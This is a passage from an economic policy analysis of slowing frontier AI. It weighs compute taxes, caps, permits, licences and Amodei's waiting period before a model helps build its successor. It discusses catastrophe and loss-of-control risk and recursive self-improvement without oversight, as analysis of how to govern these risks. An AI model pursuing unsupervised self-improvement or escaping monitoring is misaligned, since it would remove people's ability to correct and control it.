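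The elasticity of demand for compute cannot stay at 0.5 when tax rates are very high. A developer that spent $10 billion a year on compute before a 22,400% tax would have to spend $150 billion a year after it to buy a fifteenth as much. The developer would run out of money and buy even less, so the largest figures in the tables overstate the tax needed.

However, the tax may need to be higher than the formula implies, because the formula uses the price that the developer pays, and a chip maker with a large profit margin may absorb part of the tax. For the chip in the earlier example, which costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, doubling the price to buyers could take a tax of $70,000 instead of $40,000.

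A government could try to measure the elasticity by starting with a modest tax. If a 25% tax reduced compute purchases by 20%, the elasticity would be about 1, and if it reduced them by 11%, about 0.5. But the leading developers' compute grows several times over each year. Officials would struggle to detect a difference of nine percentage points when they didn't know whether purchases might have grown by 250% or 350% without the tax. Data on ordinary cloud customers would be easier to collect, but those customers are not competing to build the most capable model, so their elasticity may be different.

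### Starting from the harm

The rate of a Pigouvian tax depends only on the harm to others, so it can be set without estimating the price elasticity of demand for compute, but it doesn't guarantee any particular delay. Under the theory, a developer that still wants the compute after paying the tax is right to go ahead.

The expected harm from a training run is the probability of catastrophe it adds, multiplied by the loss. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. The table applies this to a $1 billion run. The last column shows the delay if every developer paid the same percentage tax on all its compute, assuming an elasticity of 1 and G at 15.

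| Added chance of catastrophe from one run | Pigouvian tax | Tax as a share of cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | 8% | 10 days |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 80% | 2.6 months |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | 800% | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | 800,000% | Nobody could pay |

Informed people's estimates of the probability span a wider range than this table. Faivre and Cen report the general objection that a corrective tax works poorly when officials cannot estimate the social cost, and they call the probability of catastrophe from frontier AI inherently speculative. A government can usually revise a tax on smoke or sugar as it sees the damage, but if an AI catastrophe is irreversible, the government will not learn in time that its rate was too low.

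No company could pay for the harm afterwards, either. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that rules applied after the event, particularly legal liability, outperform restrictions applied beforehand in many scenarios. That is a serious argument for leaving ordinary AI harms to the courts. But if a developer with $500 billion in assets causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to be careful. After human extinction, no court would exist to hold the developer liable. A tax paid in advance avoids this problem, although a tax of $8 trillion a run would amount to a ban.

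A fuel tax suits millions of drivers because each litre does about the same damage and officials could not decide how far each person should drive. But probably fewer than twenty companies could train a model near the frontier, so officials could examine their plans one at a time. Harm is also not proportional to compute, because the first company to reach a new capability may add much more risk than the fifth to reproduce it, even if both training runs are the same size.

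AI developers disagree about the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes fall short when developers' beliefs about risk differ. A full Pigouvian calculation would also subtract the benefits that developers create for others without being paid, such as published discoveries that help other laboratories find medicines. For an ordinary model, that might turn the right tax into a subsidy.

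Both methods must deal with uncertainty about the progress of safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper to Gan's, compares rules that fix the dates of development with rules that fix the risk. The risk under fixed dates and the length of the delay under a fixed risk both depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. The paper shows that a government can guarantee both the risk and the length of the delay only if it knows a minimum for that productivity. In a classic comparison, the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed whether to fix a price or a quantity under such uncertainty.

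### Slow adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives economic reasons to introduce a powerful technology gradually even if it is probably safe. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more optimistic, so it should start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as the perceived risk falls.

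In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts that they cite. If there is a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't stop using it, and the yearly damage in each is one to five times its output. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for more powerful technology because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short wait loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future.

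Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this, as a share of a sector's output, is

tax = (chance of disaster × yearly arrival rate × chance of being stuck × damage the firm ignores) / (discount rate − growth rate)

In one example, a disaster would do damage worth four times a sector's output, and the firm would bear half of it. With growth of 2.6% and a discount rate of 4%, the tax starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.014, or 71% of output. It falls to about 30% after 20 years without a disaster. If growth is 3.8% instead, the tax starts at 500% of output.

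This sensitivity is the model's main weakness as a guide to rates. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, so it can't be applied to the 30% growth in Barnett's definition of transformative AI. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people find out about harms mostly by using AI, they learn less by waiting. Gan mentions another model by Joshua Gans in which learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption.

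In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a separate tax for each sector would produce the ideal order and speed of adoption, but officials would need detailed knowledge of the damage in every sector. A single rate for all sectors usually falls short because it cannot change who adopts first. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be very harmful to democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms would keep using AI at a tax that drove out harmless users. A rule that barred the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date could correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform tax combined with such a rule generally does better than either one alone, but they do not show that bans are better than taxes. Their results apply only to when AI is deployed, because nobody in the model decides how fast to develop it.

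### Taxes in a race between developers

A tax on compute makes safety research more expensive along with everything else. Jensen and colleagues ask when it would nevertheless make AI safer. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. Better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. With identical developers, dearer compute improves safety if and only if

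θ > α / β

where α measures how strongly safety responds to safety compute, β how strongly performance responds to performance compute, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The condition means that if a developer doubled everything it spent, its system would become more dangerous.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. A tax that halves its compute, without changing how it divides what remains, raises that chance to 83% if θ is 1.5 but lowers it to 77% if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. People who fear that AI will become much harder to control as it gets smarter implicitly believe that θ is high, so they have reason to support the tax. The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out any benefit from having more of it.

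In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how quickly three developers move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts more of its compute into capability research arrives sooner and is more likely to win the market, but it bears only a third of the danger that its haste adds. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. He also chose the strength of the competition so that the developers would put half of their compute into capability research.

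In the model, halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the transition by 4.1 months, close to the central estimate for a rule that halves compute. The best common rule that adds no more than 12 months cuts the research share from 50% to 7.7% and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%. With an elasticity of 1, that cut would require a tax of about 550% on research compute, compared with 300% to 450% in the calculation above.

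Without a limit on delay, the best rule for the three companies reduces the research share to 0.06%. The transition then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. A tax would have to be about 83,000% to do this, which would in practice be a prohibition.

Gan's figures also imply a harm-based charge. The companies would choose the 69-month path if each had to pay about 2.7% of its expected value for every month it finished sooner. For a company worth $500 billion, that is $13 billion a month. The charge covers only the losses that the companies impose on one another, and would be much higher if it included everyone else's losses.

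In this model, delay helps by giving safety researchers time to learn how to make later, stronger systems less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to the systems that already exist. Gan finds that if safety research made no progress, slower development would only add to this exposure and increase the risk. Anyone who proposes a tax to gain time therefore needs a plausible account of what safety researchers will do with that time.

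### Growth against extinction

A government also has to decide how much risk to accept for faster growth. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. The best policy depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and on whether well-being from consumption has an upper limit.

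The right tax rate depends heavily on how much people benefit from extra income as they get richer. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If every doubling of their income adds the same amount to their well-being, they should accept up to a 43% chance of extinction in exchange for a hundredfold increase in income. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should accept at most 14%, even for unlimited wealth. Evidence from ordinary incomes cannot easily settle which assumption is right for a world a hundred times richer.

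Faster growth might also reduce risk. If stagnation is dangerous, for instance because a poorer world stays vulnerable to pandemics for longer, speeding through a dangerous period can lower the total risk. Gan attributes a result of this kind to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Their model treats all technology as advancing at a single speed, so it does not cover a tax that slows capability research and pays for safety research.

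### Rates that rise with the size of the run

If larger runs are more dangerous per operation, the rate should rise with size. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, thezvi proposes a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with model size, compute and data. He was responding to a suggestion to tax each call to a language model, which he thought would make matters worse because, like a flat charge per token, it favours the most powerful models. He added that the tax would cause little delay unless it made up most of the price of using a model.

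If the tax rate rises with the size of a run, officials do not have to raise it every year as the industry grows. Suppose the law makes the price of each operation, including tax, proportional to the size of the run. A run twice as large then costs four times as much. Developers who could otherwise have increased their largest run fivefold each year could now increase it only about 2.2 times, the square root of five. If methods kept improving at the old pace, this would delay a thousandfold gain in effective compute by 13 months. However, a steeper schedule also increases the amount a developer saves by dividing one large run into several.

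*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) supports the opposite tax schedule, with no tax on additional research until the developer reaches a hard limit. In its model, a developer learns privately about the harms and benefits of its technology as it works, and the regulator does not know what the developer may discover. This rule has the best guaranteed result because an untaxed developer stays as sensitive as possible to what it learns, including reasons to stop.

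### Credits for safety work

A tax on all research compute would discourage safety experiments too, so legislators might offer a tax credit for them. Faivre and Cen mention credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, but warn that such credits make a tax harder to define and easier to game. The line between safety research and product development is especially unclear, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A company could therefore claim the credit for work it would have done anyway.

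More safety work can also make developers more willing to move faster. In Gan's model, requiring all three developers to put 25% of their compute into safety instead of 5% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the developers didn't also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving no compute to serve customers. A credit for safety therefore works better alongside a tax on capability research than in place of one.

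Credits given to only some companies have less predictable effects. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy may do harm. Helping a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety, while helping one that is much more cautious usually improves it. Officials would have to judge how cautious each company really was, and every company would have reason to appear cautious.

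### What to do with the money

With an elasticity of 1, developers spend the same total whatever the tax, so the government's share approaches their whole compute budget as the rate rises. A 100% tax takes half of the budget and a 1,400% tax takes 93%. With an elasticity of 2, revenue peaks at a rate of 100% and then declines. A legislature that came to depend on the money would then have a reason to stop at 100%, which delays progress by about six months, even if it had wanted a delay of a year.

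Supervising AI would take only a small part of the revenue. Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 federal budget included up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests advanced models. A 1% tax on compute would delay progress by little more than a day, but at its recent rate of spending, Anthropic alone would pay about $400 million a year, enough to fund 40 such offices. American tobacco regulation already relies partly on fees from tobacco companies. The tax revenue would go to the AI regulator automatically only if the law reserved it for that purpose.

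Tax revenue could also pay for safety research, an idea that Jones raised for a tax on GPUs. Gan asks whether compute for safety should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from research also slows development, but makes customers wait for better models. He finds that taking it from research sacrifices less when research uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Spending on safety early is better because knowledge gained at the start makes every later model safer. Some of the benefit would depend on whether independent researchers had access to the most capable systems.

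The largest proposed uses of the revenue come from people who expect AI to replace most work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once AI can do every essential task, income will go increasingly to the owners of compute and robots, and that lasting reductions in inequality would then require giving everyone a share of that capital or a basic income paid for by taxing it. Such payments need a large and growing stock of compute, which a tax for delay is meant to prevent. A government might reasonably want to tax research heavily until advanced AI is safe, then tax capital at a lower rate.

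### What people lose by waiting

World output is more than $100 trillion a year. If AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, delaying it by a year would leave output about 1% lower in every later year, a loss of over $1 trillion a year at the economy's present size. Loss of life may be a stronger objection to delay, since around 60 million people die each year and advanced AI might have saved some of them.

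In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the timing of superintelligence from the point of view of people now alive. His simplest model compares launching it with never doing so. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but would live 1,000 years after a successful launch, has the same life expectancy either way if the chance of catastrophe is 96%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting that risk. His fuller models allow people to wait while safety research improves. They also allow for the possibility that people care less about distant years and that extra years are worth less than earlier ones. These changes can favour longer waits.

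The choice between launching now and launching in a year is more relevant to a tax. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and survivors would live very long lives. A person with probability m of dying in the next year gains from waiting if the delay lowers that chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 × m. At the world's average death rate of roughly 0.75% a year, it has to fall by 0.6 percentage points. The figure is less than 0.1 points for a healthy 30-year-old and about 4 points for an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year.

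By this standard, even people who give no weight to future generations should support a year's delay if it lowers the risk by anything close to the 28 points assumed in Gan's scenario. They should oppose it if safety researchers have little to work on until more capable models exist. The dispute is then mostly about how fast the risk falls during a delay, which largely determines whether a tax in the hundreds of per cent would save or lose lives overall.

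Critics say Bostrom neglects other ways to extend life. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, or even a reliable prospect of one, could justify waiting much longer for AI, perhaps 50 years. But while he models the progress of safety research in detail, he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Critics also point out that rapid AI development could harm people now alive, through unemployment or concentrated power, as well as benefit them.

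Others reject the focus on the present generation. If people who might live in the distant future count equally, extinction would destroy so many possible lives that even a tiny reduction in risk would justify a long delay. Defenders of faster development reply that this reasoning makes the interests of 8 billion living people almost irrelevant, and that a government that blocks a cure has harmed the patients who die without it. Their opponents answer that the disease killed those patients, and that failing to speed up a cure is different from releasing something that might kill everyone. A government setting the tax rate has to take a position on this, because how much it charges for risk depends on whose lives it counts.

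## Caps, licences and waiting periods as alternatives to a tax

A government that limits compute directly does not have to guess a tax rate. It knows how much compute developers will use, but not how much the limit will cost them. Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his model, a limit does better than a tax if the harm from each extra unit rises faster as the total grows than the loss to companies from each further cut. A tax does better if the loss rises faster.

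Suppose a regulator thinks that 100 units of research compute is the right amount. It believes the hundredth unit is worth $10 million to developers and does $10 million of harm to everyone else, and that each further unit is worth $0.1 million less to developers. It can set a cap of 100 units or a tax of $10 million a unit, and if its figures are right, both give the same result. But if every unit is actually worth $2 million more to developers than the regulator thought, they will buy 120 units under the tax and still use only 100 under the cap.

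| Growth in harm per extra unit | Best amount in hindsight | Loss from the tax | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 million | 117 units | $0.7 million | $16.7 million |
| $0.5 million | 103 units | $83 million | $3.3 million |

Doubling the regulator's error would quadruple every loss in the table without changing which instrument does better in each row, so greater uncertainty about costs only makes the choice more important. In the basic model, uncertainty about the harm favours neither instrument unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a quantity limit gains an advantage when an activity tends to be most harmful in the circumstances where companies value it most. That could well be true of AI, since a developer close to automating its own research would pay very high prices for more chips.

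### What each side has to assume

felipecalerof would use caps against catastrophe, where he expects harm to jump at some level of capability, and taxes against unemployment and other social harms that grow more smoothly. He sees the usual advantage of a tax, that the most valuable uses continue while the least valuable stop, but notes that it becomes a drawback if the buyers willing to pay most also create the most risk.

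Supporters of a cap have to assume that harm rises steeply at some point and that officials can set the limit below it. Suppose instead that catastrophe becomes possible once a training run reaches some size between 10^27 and 10^31 operations, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. Expected harm then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, so there is no steep rise for the cap to stay below. A cap at 10^29 would have an even chance of being too high. Officials might still want a cap, but Weitzman's argument would give them less support.

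Supporters of a tax have to assume that developers respond to prices in a way officials can predict, or that officials will have time to correct the rate. Under the formula in the previous section, a 290% tax delays progress by a year if the elasticity of demand is 2 and by three months if it is 0.5. A cap set at half the expected compute halves compute use in either case, but its effect on the industry is much harder to predict. As felipecalerof points out, a limit that is too tight could ruin companies the government wanted to keep, while a loose one might do nothing until developers' demand for compute reached it.

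A tax at a fixed rate also holds back less research each year, because developers will pay more for the same chips as models become more valuable. This reduces the pressure to evade the tax, but the government must keep raising the rate to maintain the delay.

Neither instrument stops methods from improving, so capabilities would keep growing even under a fixed cap.

### A pause above 10^25 operations

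The Sanders-Casar bill, which is still in committee, would set a cap of zero on new work above a compute threshold. According to The Standard, the House version covers systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that number every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. Violators could face prison and a ten-year ban from the industry.

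The pause's threshold of 10^25 operations is half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years ago, in March 2023. The largest models today use about a hundred times the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. The pause would therefore stop many companies that are nowhere near building superintelligence.

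Better training methods make the threshold less strict than this comparison suggests. If their efficiency has improved threefold a year for four years, a training run of 10^25 operations now achieves what would have taken about 8 × 10^26 in 2022, or 40 times GPT-4's compute. To keep the threshold at the same capability, officials would have to cut it by two thirds every year, and it would reach 10^24 in about two years. Each cut would extend the rule to smaller companies, so officials would face pressure to raise the threshold.

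The ban on modification could also stop useful work. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations to train. If the law made no exceptions, a hospital could not fine-tune the model for medical notes, and Meta could not retrain it to remove a dangerous behaviour.

Nobody can say how long the pause would last. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. A new AI department might take as long, and its opponents could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm its head. A president who wanted to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules.

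The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, proposes a lower limit. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training above 10^24 operations and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. Countries would also have to supervise any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to require supervision could not quickly exceed the training limit. The draft also restricts some research on methods, which a compute limit alone would not cover.

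Someone who believes that any system much stronger than today's could kill everyone has good reason to prefer MIRI's numbers, because losing money to a limit that is too low is better than risking everyone's death with one that is too high. Someone who thinks the danger is several generations away would see the same treaty as giving up most of AI's benefits for little gain in safety.

### A research cap with a tax below it

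Felipecalerof rejects short pauses because he thinks time is more useful at some points than at others. He calls the useful period a critical window, when models are close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the danger but cannot yet do the damage. Safety researchers can run better experiments then, and the models can help.

Suppose the window opens when effective compute is ten times today's level and closes when it is a hundred times. At the old pace of fifteenfold growth a year, developers pass through it in about ten months. If a law stops training for six months now, they enter the window later but still take ten months to cross it, or less if unused chips and methods have built up. If the law instead limits physical compute to doubling each year, and methods still improve threefold a year, they take 15 months to cross it.

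This argument depends on safety work becoming much more productive as the danger approaches. Felipecalerof accepts that a full pause may be right if safety work doesn't become more productive, if harm arrives very suddenly, or if there are no warning signs. He also warns that staying inside the window for a long time raises the risk that someone steals the model. A slowdown could therefore leave everyone worse off if researchers and officials do not use it.

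His design combines a yearly cap on each company's research compute with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. He proposes no rates, but suppose the cap is 100 units, the first 50 are untaxed, and the rate on each further unit climbs evenly from zero to 300%. A company using 80 units would pay tax equal to the price of 27 units. At 100 units, it would pay tax equal to the price of 75 and could buy no more. The tax would slow the expansion of most developers, and the cap would restrict even a developer with unlimited money.

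A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Final training runs use about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one developer in one year. A company that put everything into a single run could therefore make it ten times larger than usual, which at the old pace would bring a capability forward by about ten months. The limit would also help guard against false reports of compute use, because a run that occupies a data centre for months is harder to disguise as running models for customers than small experiments are.

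Companies could earn a higher cap by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument that they can manage faster progress. This would give them a commercial reason to fund safety research. It would also give the officials who approve safety cases considerable power over which company leads.

As felipecalerof acknowledges, limits on individual companies hold back only the leaders, so competitors catch up and more companies end up near the dangerous level at once. Published research and ideas that spread between companies would also keep improving everyone's methods. He suggests that a limit for the whole field might be necessary as well, and that officials would have to count related firms together so that a developer could not evade its limit by splitting in two.

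The tax on deployment in his plan would depend on how AI affects jobs. If the most capable systems replace workers while weaker ones help them, the tax would rise with capability. If replacement depends on the amount of AI in use, a flat rate would be enough, and if little replacement occurs, there would be no tax. As with a token tax, employers could avoid a high rate by switching to open-weight models.

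Because governments decide slowly, he considers automatic triggers, which would tighten the limits once some measurement passed a set value. This could be, for example, the pace at which capability indices rise or the share of compute a company devotes to its own research. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to rely on one number. A trigger set at a doubling of the pace might or might not have gone off, since the evaluators thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

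### Tradable permits

In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a fixed number of allowances and the market sets their price. A company that wants more must buy them from one that can manage with fewer. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a system to make AI more efficient, cut its emissions and help smaller firms compete. Their system targets the compute that companies use for deployment, so it would need substantial changes to delay training.

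The way officials distribute allowances would decide much of the result. Under grandfathering, each company receives a fraction of its past use:

allowance = γ × past use

If γ is 0.9, a developer that used 100 units last year gets 90 and a newcomer gets none. Under benchmarking, the allowance depends on current output and on how much an efficient company would pollute, or how much compute it would use, to produce that output. Bornstein and Bedi say benchmarking is the most common way to hand out free allowances in existing pollution markets, partly because it doesn't limit output and so gives companies less reason to leave. That is a serious defect for someone who wants delay, because a developer that doubled its output at the benchmark efficiency would be entitled to twice the compute.

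Trading allowances may cause more trouble. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but felipecalerof objects that a computing operation at a leading laboratory is more dangerous than one at a start-up. Suppose five developers hold allowances for 20 units of compute each and the leader buys the other 80. The total is still 100, but the leader has five times the compute it would have had without trade, and at the old pace it would reach a dangerous capability about seven months sooner. A limit on how many allowances one company can hold would prevent this but would also remove much of the advantage of a market.

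Officials could at least learn from permit prices what the restriction costs. In the American market for sulphur dioxide permits in the 1990s, prices were far below most forecasts, so a tax based on those forecasts would have been much higher than necessary for the same cuts. The government could also sell extra permits at a high fixed price, as Marc Roberts and Michael Spence suggested in their 1976 work on mixed systems. That would protect the industry from an unexpectedly tight cap, but a rich developer could buy its way past a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe.

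Bornstein and Bedi mention a further option, in which a developer could pay a deposit before training and get it back with interest if its model causes no safety problem within a set time. Unlike a lawsuit after the harm, this secures some of the money in advance. However, the deposit would still be tiny compared with the worst possible harm, and the developer would lose none of it if damage appeared after the refund.

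### Permission to train or release

A licence sets a condition instead of a price or a quantity. The developer may go ahead once it shows that the next model is acceptably safe, so the delay lasts as long as that takes. This is the main idea in the legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

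| Principle | What the law would require | Could it stop development? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, and report serious incidents | No |
| Testing and audits | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others | Yes, if regulators find the risk unacceptable |
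| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside evaluators similar to that of employees | No |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help build later frontier models | It delays one use of the model |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Yes |

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps but gives no values for them, and would have a qualified agency set them. In principle, a capability threshold would still cover models that reach it with less compute as methods improve. However, the agency would still lack a reliable way to tell how dangerous an unfinished model will become.

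thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the plan but doubts that its first three principles have enough force. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and tells regulators little, and he says Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for California's SB 53 alongside its real policy. He adds that evaluators have not received full employee-like access in practice, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. Both he and Amodei want states to be free to go further than federal law, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

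Anthropic's earlier draft bill was much narrower. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the essay, says that only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, from a federal judge in Washington. It would have had to show an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That is an emergency power, whereas a licence requires the developer to make its case first, without regulators having to prove an imminent risk.

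OpenAI has also moved closer to licensing but has not asked for a licensing law. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed a federal office to evaluate the most capable models but not "to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

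OpenAI wants shared standards because a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether others are equally careful, and is put at a disadvantage by its caution. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or any penalty. A company that feared losing the race would have no reason to trust such an agreement.

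OpenAI prefers to define these thresholds by perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

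A developer can track perplexity during training and stop at an agreed value, which is impossible with a test that only works on a finished model. Perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute cap misses. But Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

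### Waiting before a model builds its successor

The newest part of Amodei's plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days after a developer has trained a much more capable model. During that time the developer could use the model for safety work but not to advance later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei intends the wait to keep AI that assists researchers from escalating out of control into full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people taking part.

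Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 120 days and needs the newest model for every step of the work. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days, an increase of 50%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to 210, an increase of 75%. Six generations would take about three years with the 60-day wait and three and a half with the 90-day wait, instead of two.

In practice, the developer would keep working with its previous model. If research with the old model goes at a fraction s of the speed possible with the new one, then

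added time = (1 − s) × length of the wait

| Wait | Nothing can proceed without the new model | Old model allows half the speed | Old model allows 80% of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 90 days | 75% | 38% | 15% |

The last column is probably closest to the present. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled in about a year. If three generations of models had contributed equally to the whole doubling, each would have raised the pace by 26%, and going back one generation would reduce it to 79% of its current level. Other causes explain part of the doubling, so the true loss may be smaller. A 60-day wait would then add less than two weeks to each cycle.

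The wait would have a larger effect if AI came to do nearly all the research and each generation was far better at it than the last. Amodei fears that situation, so it makes some sense to have the rule in place beforehand. But the time lost is never longer than the wait, and a developer whose cycle shrank to 30 days could still make several generations a year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast", according to Common Dreams, and said that nothing in the plan would stop a dramatic acceleration.

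The effect of a waiting period would depend largely on which releases trigger it. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models 48 days later. If each counted as a new generation, a 60-day wait would be longer than the gap between them. If only significantly more capable models counted, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

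Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

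Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check which jobs use the new model during the 14 days. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches still believes the pretraining delay is real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### What builds up during a pause

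The overhang objection applies to all these designs, but most strongly to a pause with a fixed end, because developers can use the chips and methods they have built up as soon as the pause ends. Anthropic's delay is a mild example, since six more weeks of progress at the old pace would let the postponed run use about 37% more effective compute than it could have in November.

Developers can still accumulate chips and research ideas during a pause. Chips continue to arrive under long contracts, and a developer can use them to serve customers until the pause ends. Researchers can still test ideas in small experiments. A shortage of compute may push them towards more efficient methods, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls had this effect on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success is only suggestive evidence of this effect, since developers with plenty of chips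 were also looking for efficient methods.

Not everything builds up during a pause. Researchers cannot learn how a very large model behaves without training one, and felipecalerof points out that reasoning methods would not have worked at the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A pause also prevents the next model from helping with research, so if AI assistance is now responsible for much of the pace of progress, methods will improve more slowly than they would have without the pause. Over several years, weaker demand for chips could slow hardware progress as well, although in the present shortage other customers might buy the chips instead.

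The table shows the estimated result of stopping large training runs for a year in which physical compute would otherwise have grown fivefold and methods improved threefold.

| What happens during the pause | Possible jump in effective compute at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods advance as usual | 15x | None |
| Chips as usual, methods at half their pace | 8.7x | 2.4 months |
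| Chips only double, methods at half their pace | 3.5x | 6.5 months |
| Neither advances | None | 12 months |

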